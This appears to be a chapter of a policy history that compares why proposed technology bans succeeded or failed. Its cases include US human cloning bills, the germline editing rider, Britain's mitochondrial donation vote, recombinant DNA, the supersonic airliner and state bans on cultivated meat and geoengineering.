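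Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting child could pass on to its own children. In December 2015, eight months after the first published experiment in editing human embryos, Congress blocked the use of the technique in pregnancies by adding about 100 words to a spending bill. Most legislators disliked cloned babies at least as much as edited ones, so dislike alone can't explain why the restriction on editing passed and the one on cloning did not.

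### The first weeks after Dolly

Constance Morella, a Maryland Republican, chaired the subcommittee that held the March hearing. She told Love and Schumacher (1997) that when she read about Dolly, she knew hearings would be necessary. She opposed human cloning but wanted to hear from somebody who did not. Legislators rarely leave such direct evidence of why they called a hearing. The timing supports her account, because nobody could have organised a protest or a large letter campaign in so few days.

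President Clinton moved just as quickly. On 24 February he asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside experts, to report within 90 days. On 4 March he barred federal funding for human cloning. *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (Clinton, 1997) explained that Congress had already stopped the health department from paying for certain embryo research, but that those limits did not explicitly cover embryos made for implantation and did not bind other agencies. His order did not restrict private laboratories and clinics.

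Everyone at a Senate hearing on 12 March agreed that the government should somehow prevent human cloning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Balance on the Cloning Issue*. Legislators could condemn the idea without making enemies at that stage, because no company sold cloned babies and hardly any voters wanted one. People also needed little technical knowledge to object. They worried about deformed infants, children who would feel like copies, and parents ordering a child to specification.

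In its June report, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission agreed that trying to clone a child would be wrong at that time because it was unsafe, but left open whether it would be wrong if it became safe. It therefore recommended a federal moratorium that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. It also advised Congress to word the law so that it would not interfere with other research. Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines on 9 June, and the Los Angeles Times noted that sharp divisions were appearing now that legislators had to draft a law.

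### One procedure with two uses

The divisions came from the biology of cloning, because the same technique has two uses. To clone an animal as the Scottish team did, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. The egg can then develop into an embryo with almost the same DNA as the donor of the body cell. Putting that embryo into a womb to produce a cloned baby is called reproductive cloning. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, a scientist keeps the embryo in a dish for a few days and then extracts its stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue, for medical research or treatment. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo.

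A ban on the procedure therefore stops both uses, while a ban on implantation prevents only the birth of cloned babies. Legislators all opposed cloned babies but had to choose between these two bans, and their choice depended largely on their views on abortion.

### Richard Seed and the vote of 1998

Cloning had slipped down the Senate's agenda by the time Richard Seed, a physicist from Illinois, announced that he would open a clinic to clone people. He first said so at a Chicago symposium in December 1997, but the news spread after he appeared on National Public Radio on 7 January. According to *Cloning*, a chronology for Congress (Wright, 2003), Seed claimed to have a team of doctors and four volunteer couples. Three days after the broadcast, Clinton used his weekly radio address to call for swift action.

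Senators introduced two rival bills in early February. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, both Democrats, proposed a ten-year ban on reproductive cloning. A day later, the Republicans Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and Judd Gregg proposed a permanent ban on creating any cloned human embryo. Trent Lott, the majority leader, promised to bring the Republican bill to the floor within weeks without sending it through committee, as Seachrist reported for the biotechnology newsletter BioWorld.

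This shortcut let opponents object to the bill without defending embryo research. In the debate of 11 February, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998), Kennedy complained that the responsible committee had not held one minute of hearings on the bill. Bond answered that Congress had held hearings on cloning the year before and that the moral question would be no clearer in six months. He also argued that a narrower ban would be unenforceable, because once laboratories were making cloned embryos, nobody could guarantee that doctors would not implant them.

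Patients' groups seem to have had more effect than either argument. Feinstein put letters in the record from patient organisations, industry groups and 27 Nobel laureates. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, had voted against the chemical weapons treaty despite thirteen newspaper editorials. In the cloning debate, he told the Senate that his parents and brother had died of cancer and that he, his wife and his daughter had all had it. Strom Thurmond, a South Carolina Republican, had a daughter with diabetes. According to Seachrist, a letter explaining how the bill could hinder diabetes treatment convinced him that the bill needed more study. Orrin Hatch, a firm opponent of abortion, pointed out that the bill did not define "embryo" or "somatic cell", the terms that determined its scope. Sponsors of bills to ban superintelligence face a similar drafting problem.

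Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00010* shows that the motion to end debate failed by 42 votes to 54. A majority voted against starting on the bill, so the filibuster's 60-vote requirement was not decisive. Eleven Republicans joined the opposition.

In the Biotechnology Industry Organization's *Senate Votes Down Effort to Expedite Ban on Human Cloning* (1998), the trade group's president called the result "a tremendous victory for biomedical research". The group officially supported the Feinstein-Kennedy bill, but according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, it made no effort to get that bill passed once the Republican one had failed. The Center campaigns for tighter rules on human genetics and is critical of the industry. Even so, the Senate did not return to the subject that year, so the request for more time served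 to avoid a law, whether or not senators like Mack intended it to.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also made a law seem less urgent. On 20 January it announced that it already had authority over human cloning and would act against anyone who tried it without permission. Feinstein and the Republican William Roth cited this as a reason to slow down. No court had tested the FDA's claim, and the agency could consider only safety and effectiveness, so it would have had no clear ground to refuse permission if cloning became safe.

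Some state legislatures did pass bans. In 1997 California outlawed reproductive cloning for five years, and in 1998 Michigan banned both reproductive and research cloning. Legislators could evidently pass either kind of ban where one side had the votes, but neither side had them in the US Senate.

### Would-be cloners testify

Interest revived in early 2001, when two groups said they were preparing to clone people. One included Panos Zavos, an American fertility specialist. The other was Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity. Dentzer reported for PBS in *Human Reproductive Cloning* that these announcements prompted a House hearing on 28 March. The witnesses included Zavos, Clonaid's director Brigitte Boisselier, university biologists and the head of a biotechnology company (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2001).

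The would-be cloners' earlier announcements had led to the hearing, where Zavos told members that he hoped to clone a person within two years, outside the United States. The Washington Post (2001) reported that Boisselier would not say where her American laboratory was, except that it was not in a state with a law against cloning. Their testimony gave the committee a public reason to go further. California Healthline's *Lawmakers Say They Will Introduce Restrictions on Cloning* quoted a committee spokesman as saying afterwards that these groups "were serious enough for us to move forward to ban human cloning".

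James Greenwood, the Republican who chaired the hearing, proposed to ban reproductive cloning for ten years and make research laboratories register, but his bill never left committee. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, proposed to ban research cloning as well, and had the support of his party's leaders and President George W. Bush. The House passed the final version of Weldon's bill on 31 July 2001, fifteen days after it was introduced. The vote was 265 to 162, with 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents in favour.

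Views on abortion do not explain every vote. The Center for Genetics and Society counted twelve liberal Democrats among Weldon's supporters, eight of whom had perfect voting records on abortion rights. Some on the left opposed research cloning because they feared it would create a market in human eggs or be a step towards genetic selection. But twelve votes made little difference in the House, and the Senate had few such members.

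### Why the Senate could not pass either ban

In November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a small Massachusetts company, announced that it had cloned human embryos, none of which grew beyond six cells. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, then tried to attach a six-month moratorium on all human cloning to a pension bill. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, delayed the issue by promising a separate debate in the spring. The National Institutes of Health's *Legislative Updates* records four Senate committee hearings between December and March, and twelve cloning bills introduced by members of both chambers over the two years of that Congress. Seven of the bills would have banned only reproductive cloning, and five would have banned research cloning too.

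On 10 April 2002, Bush endorsed Brownback's broad ban and 40 Nobel laureates came out against it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). By then each side seemed to be a few votes short of a majority. In June, Brownback rejected Daschle's offer of a debate without amendments, and the promised debate never took place. He tried instead to add a ban on patenting cloned embryos to a terrorism insurance bill. Russo's *Cloning ban delayed* reports that the Senate blocked this amendment by voting 65 to 31 to limit debate.

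Everyone in the chamber opposed cloning babies, but the chamber could not ban it because each side preferred no law to the other side's law.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of embryo research | Ban all human cloning | No law | Ban only cloned babies |
| Supporters of research cloning | Ban only cloned babies | No law | Ban all human cloning |

The preferences in the first row are less obvious than those in the second. If the law let a laboratory create a cloned embryo but made it a crime to implant one, every cloned embryo would have to die. Joel Brind, a biologist whose letter Bond put in the record in 1998, called such a law "worse than no legislation at all" for this reason. Suppose 45 senators had the first set of preferences, 45 had the second, and ten would vote for either ban. Each bill would get 55 votes, too few to overcome a filibuster,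 even though all 100 senators wanted to prevent the birth of cloned babies.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush had appointed, split in the same way in July 2002. Its members unanimously recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning, and seven wanted to allow it under regulation. Brownback also tested support for a moratorium instead of a permanent ban, and his opponents considered tighter rules for laboratories, but the two sides did not reach a compromise.

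In December 2002 Clonaid claimed, without offering evidence, that the first cloned baby had been born. Two months later the House rejected, by 231 to 174, a substitute that would have allowed research cloning, then passed Weldon's ban again by 241 to 155. The Senate again did not vote on it. Weldon and Brownback reintroduced the bill in the next Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it again failed to become law. By then the main debate had shifted to federal funding for research on stem cells from ordinary embryos.

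The Senate's rules were only part of the obstacle to agreement, because the United Nations stalled over the same question. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States and others insisted that it also cover research cloning. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration.

### Britain closes a gap in nineteen days

Britain already regulated embryo research under its Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which required a licence to create or use human embryos outside the body. In the winter of 2000–01, both houses of Parliament voted to let the regulator license embryo research for a wider range of diseases, and members understood that this would include research on cloned embryos. The House of Commons approved the change by 366 to 174.

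The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, then challenged the policy in court. It argued that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, because the Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation and cloning involves no fertilisation. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001. The party had wanted to show that ministers could not license research cloning, but the ruling also meant that no British law prevented anyone from cloning a baby. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, was talking publicly about doing so.

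Ministers introduced a bill within a week. The Commons took it through every stage in one day, and it became law on 4 December. It dealt only with implantation, so it did not settle the argument over research. Some members objected to its speed and narrow scope, but the government controlled the timetable and had a large majority. Appeal judges later overturned the High Court's ruling, so the gap in the law that had alarmed Parliament may never have existed.

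Seed's announcement in 1998 had similarly alarmed American senators, who also tried to pass a bill within days. The British bill was far less contentious because Parliament had voted on research ten months earlier. Ministers could also present it as repairing a licensing system that most members already accepted, whereas the United States had no such system.

### How the germline rider works

In April 2015 Junjiu Huang and his colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first experiment to edit the genes of human embryos. They used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to correct a gene that causes a blood disorder. None of the embryos could have developed into a baby. The editing worked in only a few of the 86 they injected and often changed DNA in unintended places. Some American scientists had called for restraint the month before, much as biologists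 had over recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

A House science subcommittee heard testimony on germline editing on 16 June. The next day, the Appropriations Committee's spending bill for the FDA included a clause against it (Reardon, 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*). The two committees were separate, and the clause must have been ready before the hearing, so the testimony cannot have prompted it. Congress enacted the clause that December. People often call it the Aderholt Amendment after its sponsor, Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican.

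The rider works through the FDA's ordinary procedure for clinical trials:

1. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, which treats an edited embryo as such a product.
2. Normally, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.
3. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging an application to create or modify an embryo with a heritable genetic change, and the law treats any such application as never received.
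4. The 30 days therefore never start, and going ahead without the FDA's permission would break existing law.

Without the third step, Congress would only have forbidden the FDA to review these applications. The 30 days might then have run out with nobody allowed to object, and the trial could have begun.

Because the rider stops only clinical use, it avoids most of the dispute that defeated the cloning bills. Scientists with private money can still edit embryos in the laboratory, and few patients lose much. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who are certain to pass one of 19 genetic diseases to every embryo. Nearly all other couples at risk can instead have their embryos screened and implant a healthy one. Research cloning, by contrast, offered hope to millions of people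 with diabetes, cancer and Parkinson's disease, whose organisations already knew how to lobby senators.

Congress also has to pass spending bills, so a member who dislikes one clause is unlikely to vote against the FDA's whole budget over it. Congress has therefore never had to settle the questions a standalone bill would raise, such as whether the ban should end once editing is safe.

Expert opinion did not drive the rider's renewal. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that the organisers of an international summit in December 2015 opposed clinical use for the time being. In 2017 the US National Academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases and did not call for a prohibition, but Congress still renewed the rider in the same terms.

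### He Jiankui and the attempt to drop the rider

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. The girls did not need the edit, since there are established ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child, and no one knew how the edit would affect their health.

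China's 2003 guidelines prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos but carried no specific criminal penalty. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, with practising medicine illegally, and a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. A year later China's legislature made it a crime, effective March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Embarrassment over the scandal very likely prompted the law, since the new offence closely fitted the gap the scandal had exposed. However, Chinese legislators rarely oppose what the party leadership puts before them, so the law is better evidence of what moved the leadership than of what moved legislators.

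US legislators came close to loosening their restriction six months after the twins' birth became public. Democrats had won control of the House, and in May 2019 an appropriations subcommittee left the rider out of its bill. The full committee put it back on 4 June. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* describes a brief meeting and a bipartisan agreement. The committee acted by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019), so individual members' votes were not recorded.

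The birth of the edited twins may have made it harder to defend dropping the rider, but a simpler explanation for its survival is that it was already in the bill every year. Removing it looked like a decision to permit edited babies, and no sizeable group was asking for that. Those with the best case for removing it wanted mitochondrial replacement, a different procedure that Britain had already allowed.

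### Britain votes to permit a heritable change

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry 37 genes. Children inherit these genes only from their mothers, and faults in them can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own nucleus removed. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

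The House of Commons voted to permit mitochondrial donation on 3 February 2015, by 382 to 128, after a 90-minute debate. The House of Lords followed three weeks later, by 280 to 48. The parties let members vote as they wished. Opponents raised many of the objections Americans had raised to cloning, including the risk to the child and a slide towards designer babies, and newspapers wrote about "three-parent babies". Moral unease drew plenty of attention to the subject in Britain too, but it did not lead to a ban.

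The short debate followed years of preparation. In 2008 Parliament let ministers propose an exception for mitochondrial disease to the general ban on heritable changes. The fertility regulator then commissioned three scientific reviews and held a public consultation. The exception covered only mitochondrial disease, and the regulator would have to approve each clinic and each patient. Members could also meet women who had lost several children to the disease. Because the exception was narrow, a legislator could vote to help these families without endorsing genetic modification in general. The law still prohibits edits to an embryo's nuclear DNA.

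In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the procedure, all of them healthy at birth.

American families had no such option, because the FDA regards mitochondrial donation as a heritable modification that the rider covers. In February 2016, two months after Congress adopted the rider, a panel that the FDA had commissioned concluded that cautious trials could be ethically acceptable if doctors used only male embryos, whose mitochondria would not pass to later generations. By then an American doctor, John Zhang, had carried out the procedure in Mexico for a Jordanian couple, whose son was born that April. When Zhang later wanted to market the procedure, the FDA told him that the law did not let it accept an application.

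Britain and the United States took opposite positions on the same technique in the same year. National attitudes may explain part of this, but the procedures also differed. Parliament voted specifically on mitochondrial donation, after years of review. The American provision was in a spending bill of some 2,000 pages, and few members of Congress probably thought about it when they voted.

### Companies challenge the restriction

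For a decade the rider prohibited something that almost no American company wanted to do, but this changed in 2025. NPR (2025) reported that Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, had started Manhattan Genomics, the first company to announce that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Observers told NPR that the Trump administration might relax the rules because it disliked regulation and supported fertility treatment. The company said it was lobbying to revise the rider. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie then set up Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

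Two other firms, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, have reported similar ambitions. Preventive says it wants to prevent serious disease, while Bootstrap Bio also advertises intelligence and height. Undark reports that both have considered working abroad, Preventive in the United Arab Emirates and Bootstrap Bio in a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, where it might test gene editing on adults. Tie has said that Origin will operate only in the United States. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026), she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to treatments the FDA has not approved, as a way past the federal limits. This plan looks weak because state laws cannot override a federal one.

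Investors in these firms like to cite a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition a baby would have at birth. In the same survey, majorities in 16 of those countries called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so a legislator could cite it in support of either position.

In May 2025 two scientific societies for gene and cell therapy, one American and one international, and an industry body, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their leaders thought the research needed to understand the risks would take well over a decade. Many of the Alliance's members also had a commercial reason to want a moratorium. They develop gene therapies for patients who have already been born, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business, while a moratorium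 would cost them little, like the restriction DuPont supported in 1986.

Congress has responded mainly by renewing the rider. The House spending bill for fiscal 2027, which passed on 4 June 2026, includes it as section 734. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026), a review of the bill by lawyers who specialise in the FDA, calls the section notable and suggests that it may be a step towards tighter constraints. The review does not mention that Congress has been renewing the rider for more than ten years.

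## Failed bans, quick bans and large-sample studies

Chemical weapons, landmines, CFCs, human cloning and germline editing are well-known cases partly because legislators acted on them or came close. Studying only such cases creates a selection problem, because whatever they have in common will look important even if the proposals that died in committee had it too.

Suppose campaigners have proposed 200 technology bans and legislatures have enacted ten. Suppose also that prominent scientists gave warnings in eight of the ten successes and 152 of the 190 failures. The success rate is then 5 percent both with a warning (8 of 160) and without one (2 of 40). A historian who studied only the ten enacted bans might still conclude that warnings are nearly essential, because eight of the ten had one.

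Nobody has a full list of failed bans, and technologies that governments quietly dropped leave few records. We can still use individual cases to test particular claims, such as whether scientific alarm and protest are necessary or sufficient for a ban. Gene splicing drew both in the 1970s, but no federal law followed, so they are not sufficient. They are not necessary either, since several American states have recently banned cultivated meat or solar geoengineering with little of either.

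### The gene-splicing law that never passed

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms, for instance by putting a virus's gene into a bacterium. In 1974 leading American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, because an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biology, turned many of the principles agreed at Asilomar into rules.

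On the day the rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). After a second hearing on 7 July, the council imposed a moratorium and appointed a review board of residents. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute, gives the moratorium's length as half a year. The board heard 75 hours of testimony. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, it decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed in February 1977, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had led the opposition, voted in favour.

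Congress was busy with the subject by then. In March protesters disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum on the research with songs and a banner quoting Hitler. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that by May a Senate committee had three bills and a House subcommittee had four. Over several years members introduced 16 bills, most of which would have regulated the research. Many people expected one to pass, but none did, so Congress failed to enact even a measure milder than a ban.

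Supporters of a law disagreed about whether it should override stricter local rules like those in Cambridge. Universities wanted it to. According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard dropped its support for one House bill when an amendment weakened the override clause, and a committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. The version that cleared committee in 1978 restored the clause. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill had no strong override because he wanted to let communities set tougher rules. The cloning bills later failed in a similar way, as there was general agreement that Congress should act but not on how far the law should reach.

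The scientists who raised the alarm also changed their minds. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, supported the original pause, came to regret it and campaigned against any legislation. No accident occurred, and the NIH relaxed its rules as experience accumulated. The rules probably also made a law seem less urgent, much as the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority over cloning did in 1998. Yet the rules did not bind privately funded laboratories, a gap that critics had pointed out to the NIH, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

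Alarm and protest produced hearings, bills and a committee vote, but not a law. Haas's theory of expert influence fits this case fairly well, since Congress lost interest as experts became less worried. Wilson's theory fits too, because universities were organised and had a lot to lose. The two explanations are hard to separate because many of the experts worked for the universities.

### Why the supersonic airliner lost its funding

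In the 1960s the federal government began paying Boeing to develop a supersonic transport (SST), a passenger plane that would compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. According to Voteview, the Senate voted 52 to 41 on 3 December 1970 to strike $289.9 million for the SST from a spending bill. The House and Senate compromised by funding the project until the following March, when each would vote again.

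President Nixon, the aviation industry and labour unions all wanted funding for the SST to continue, but the House voted to end it. The count was 218 to 204 according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*, and 215 to 204 according to the newspaper's later report, *Senate Defeats SST*. Nixon telephoned one wavering Republican senator and wrote to another before the Senate voted on 24 March 1971, but he lost by 51 to 46. Seventeen Republicans, more than a third of the party's senators, voted against him, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. Boeing laid off over 5,000 workers. The House revived the project in May, but the Senate rejected the funding again, by 58 to 37 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*).

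This fits poorly with Wilson's theory, because a large company and its workers faced heavy, concentrated losses and were still defeated. The budget process probably explains much of the result. Companies fighting a ban need to block it only once, but the SST needed new public money that both chambers had to approve, so here it was the opponents who needed to block only once. Congress also left anyone free to build a supersonic airliner with private money, so denying the funding was a weaker measure than a ban.

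Scientific consensus cannot explain the result. Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, said on the eve of the House vote that the planes would thin the ozone layer and cause skin cancer. But scientists still disputed this, and the chemist Harold Johnston did not publish the best-known scientific case for the claim until August 1971. Environmental groups had campaigned hard against the noise and pollution, and many members objected to the cost. The 1970 election seems to have changed little, since according to Time the 11 new senators opposed the plane by the same margin as the 11 they had replaced.

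### Banning meat that almost nobody sells

Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells in tanks instead of slaughtering animals. Federal regulators cleared the first products, two kinds of chicken, in 2023. Florida and Alabama banned cultivated meat the next year. By June 2025, Texas had become the seventh state to ban it and the fifth that year, according to News From The States' *Texas becomes seventh state to ban lab-grown meat* (2025). South Dakota followed in 2026.

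Texas legislators could not have been reacting to harm when they banned lab-grown meat. The Texas Tribune's *Only one restaurant in Texas sells lab-grown meat. Lawmakers banned it anyway* (2025) found a single sushi restaurant selling cultivated salmon, and it had started in July, after the legislature passed the ban. Lawmakers worried that the new industry could disrupt livestock markets. In Florida, the ban's sponsor, Jay Collins, told Fortune (2024) that safety was his main motive, but he also wanted to protect the state's farmers.

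That sounds like what Wilson called client politics, in which an established industry gets a law against a rival. But farm groups did not seek such protection everywhere. Fortune (2025) reported that Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, one of the country's largest pork producers, pushed for a ban, while some ranchers and farming groups told him they could compete without the government's help.

South Dakota's legislature passed a permanent ban on lab-grown meat by 45 to 22 in the House and 18 to 16 in the Senate. The bill's sponsor, Julie Auch, feared a "takeover of the livestock industry", according to Western Livestock Journal's *SD governor vetoes bill that would ban lab-grown meat*. Governor Larry Rhoden vetoed the bill in February 2026, and the state's Farm Bureau, Cattlemen's Association and retailers wrote in support of the veto (DRG News (2026)). Rhoden instead signed a moratorium that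 forbids sales from July 2026 to June 2031. Rifaat (2026) describes the moratorium as a compromise with lawmakers, who later upheld the veto.

Individual politicians promoted bans on lab-grown meat in the name of farmers, sometimes against the advice of farmers' own organisations. The politicians risked little, since the companies that would lose were small, were mostly based in other states and employed few local voters. The companies' main remaining option was to sue. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban against a challenge by the Californian firm Upside Foods, comparing the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat (Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026)). In January a judge had let the Texas ban stay in force but allowed a claim that it unlawfully restricts trade between states to proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban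 on Lab-Grown Meat Can Continue, but So Can Challenge* (2026)).

### Banning a climate technology before anyone deploys it

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has done this at scale. Tennessee banned it in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did so in 2025. Florida made some of the banned activities a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, found that Florida had never documented a violation.

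Much of the support came from people who believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals sprayed on the public. Hester and Segall estimate that roughly a tenth of Americans believe this, and report that anti-vaccination organisations coordinated bills across states. Other supporters distrusted experiments that could affect their land or weather without their consent. The sponsors were mostly Republicans. Hiar (2026) reports in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* that the GeoFight, a group of lawyers preparing to sue geoengineering start-ups, is now raising money from the same audience. It began only in February 2026, so it cannot explain the three bans.

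These laws show that a state can ban a technology without a disaster, a scientific consensus or large protests, but few such bills pass. Since 2023 legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, and three states have enacted outright bans. Those three laws are about 2.3 percent of the bills, close to the 2.4 percent of all bills that became law in the Congress of 2021–22. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) reports that legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in 2026 and that one passed. However, its list of states with bans still has only three.

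Many of the failed bills also covered cloud seeding, in which operators release silver iodide into clouds to produce rain or snow. Several western states pay for this. Hester and Segall name five states with cloud-seeding programmes where legislators proposed bans: Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. None has enacted one. SRM360, a nonprofit that tracks the subject, reported that committees in seven states, including North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming, rejected bans after scientific and environmental councils reviewed them. According to the Arizona Legislature, the state's governor vetoed a ban in 2026 on the grounds that it addressed a problem that did not exist.

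An actual experiment in Alaska led to a permit requirement rather than a ban. In the summer of 2026 the company Rainmaker tested cloud seeding near Homer, and surprised residents complained. On 20 October the local government, the Kenai Peninsula Borough, passed an ordinance that requires anyone modifying the weather to disclose their plans and get a permit. Segall, who had helped write a model permit law, described the case approvingly in the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). This is only one borough, but it suggests that a visible event need not push legislators towards the harshest option.

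### Nine cases side by side

The table compares these four cases with the five earlier ones. It lists only influences that came before the main decisions. "User" means whoever would have lost the technology.

| Case | Influences at work | Order of events | Substitute | Industry or user | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (US) | Company testimony, retired officers, some mail | Tokyo attack 1995, treaty start date set 1996, vote 1997 | Conventional weapons | Chemical firms in favour, Army giving up gas | Ratified |
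| Landmines (US) | Legislators' contact with victims | Export halt 1992, mass publicity later | Partial | Army opposed a full ban | Export halt enacted, treaty never signed |
| CFCs (US) | Scientific forecast, heavy mail, company support | Forecast 1974, spray ban 1978, ozone hole 1985, treaty 1987 | Ready for sprays, later for other uses | Opposed, then backed limits from 1986 | Ratified and enacted |
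| Human cloning (US) | Dolly, would-be cloners | Dolly ten days before first hearing | None for research cloning | Biotech firms and patients opposed a broad ban | House passed it twice, never enacted |
| Germline editing (US) | First embryo experiment, scientists' call for restraint | Experiment April 2015, rider December 2015, edited babies 2018 | Embryo screening for most couples | No organised user until 2025 | Enacted as a rider |
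| Recombinant DNA (US) | Scientists' warning, local protest | Warning 1974, most bills from 1977 | None | Universities resisted strict local rules | House committee approved a bill, none enacted |
| Supersonic airliner (US) | Environmental campaign, disputed science | Votes 1970–71, main ozone paper afterwards | Ordinary jets | Boeing and unions opposed the cut | Funding ended, no ban |
| Cultivated meat (states) | Fears for farming | Bans before sales in most places | Ordinary meat | Start-ups opposed, farm groups divided | Enacted in eight states |
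| Solar geoengineering (states) | Activists, many of them believers in chemtrails | Bans before deployment | None needed yet | Few firms, though cloud seeders had an interest | Enacted in three states |

None of the five influences matches the outcomes well. Scientists warned early about both CFCs and recombinant DNA, but only the CFC warning led to a law. Dolly the sheep prompted a hearing on cloning within days, but no federal ban followed. Opposition from industry or users matches the outcomes better. In eight of the nine cases, the ban failed if an organised user stood to lose much when legislators voted, and succeeded if none did. The exception is the SST, which depended on public money. This count treats landmines as a failure because the United States stayed out of the treaty.

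We should not put much weight on this pattern. The table lists seven possible explanations: the five influences, substitutes and user opposition. If each were a coin toss unrelated to the outcome, there would still be about a 13 percent chance that at least one matched it in eight or more of the nine cases. The coding also depends on the judgment of someone who already knows how each case ended. Counting the landmine export halt as a success, for example, would reduce the number of matches to seven.

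The nine cases are not independent. The SST dispute had made ozone a political subject before anyone worried about CFCs, and a rider on embryo editing was attractive partly because bills on cloning had failed. States also copy one another. Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* (2025) found that most geoengineering bills define the offence much as Tennessee's law does, so three state bans are weaker evidence than three independent decisions would be. State bans are also easier to pass than federal ones. All ten states that have enacted meat or geoengineering bans had Republican governors, and most state senates have no equivalent of the 60-vote rule.

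### Do the best-funded lobbyists win?

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by sampling issues before they know the outcomes. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues did this in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They identified 98 issues by asking randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they were working on, and interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials. They then followed each issue for up to four years, from the end of the Clinton presidency into George W. Bush's.

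Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues. When it did, the change was usually substantial, much as Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of long inaction and sudden bursts predicts. Differences in money between the two sides predicted the result poorly. Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude from this that money is useless, because they argue that existing policy already reflects what powerful groups won in the past, so those groups mostly need to defend it. They also argue that attempts to change policy often have wealthy allies too.

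The clearest lesson for proposed bans is that failure is normal, so a failed ban needs less explanation than a successful one. But the sample includes only issues that at least one lobbyist was working on, so it probably leaves out most calls to ban a technology.

### Whose opinions become policy?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people with middle and high incomes, recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups took a side, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

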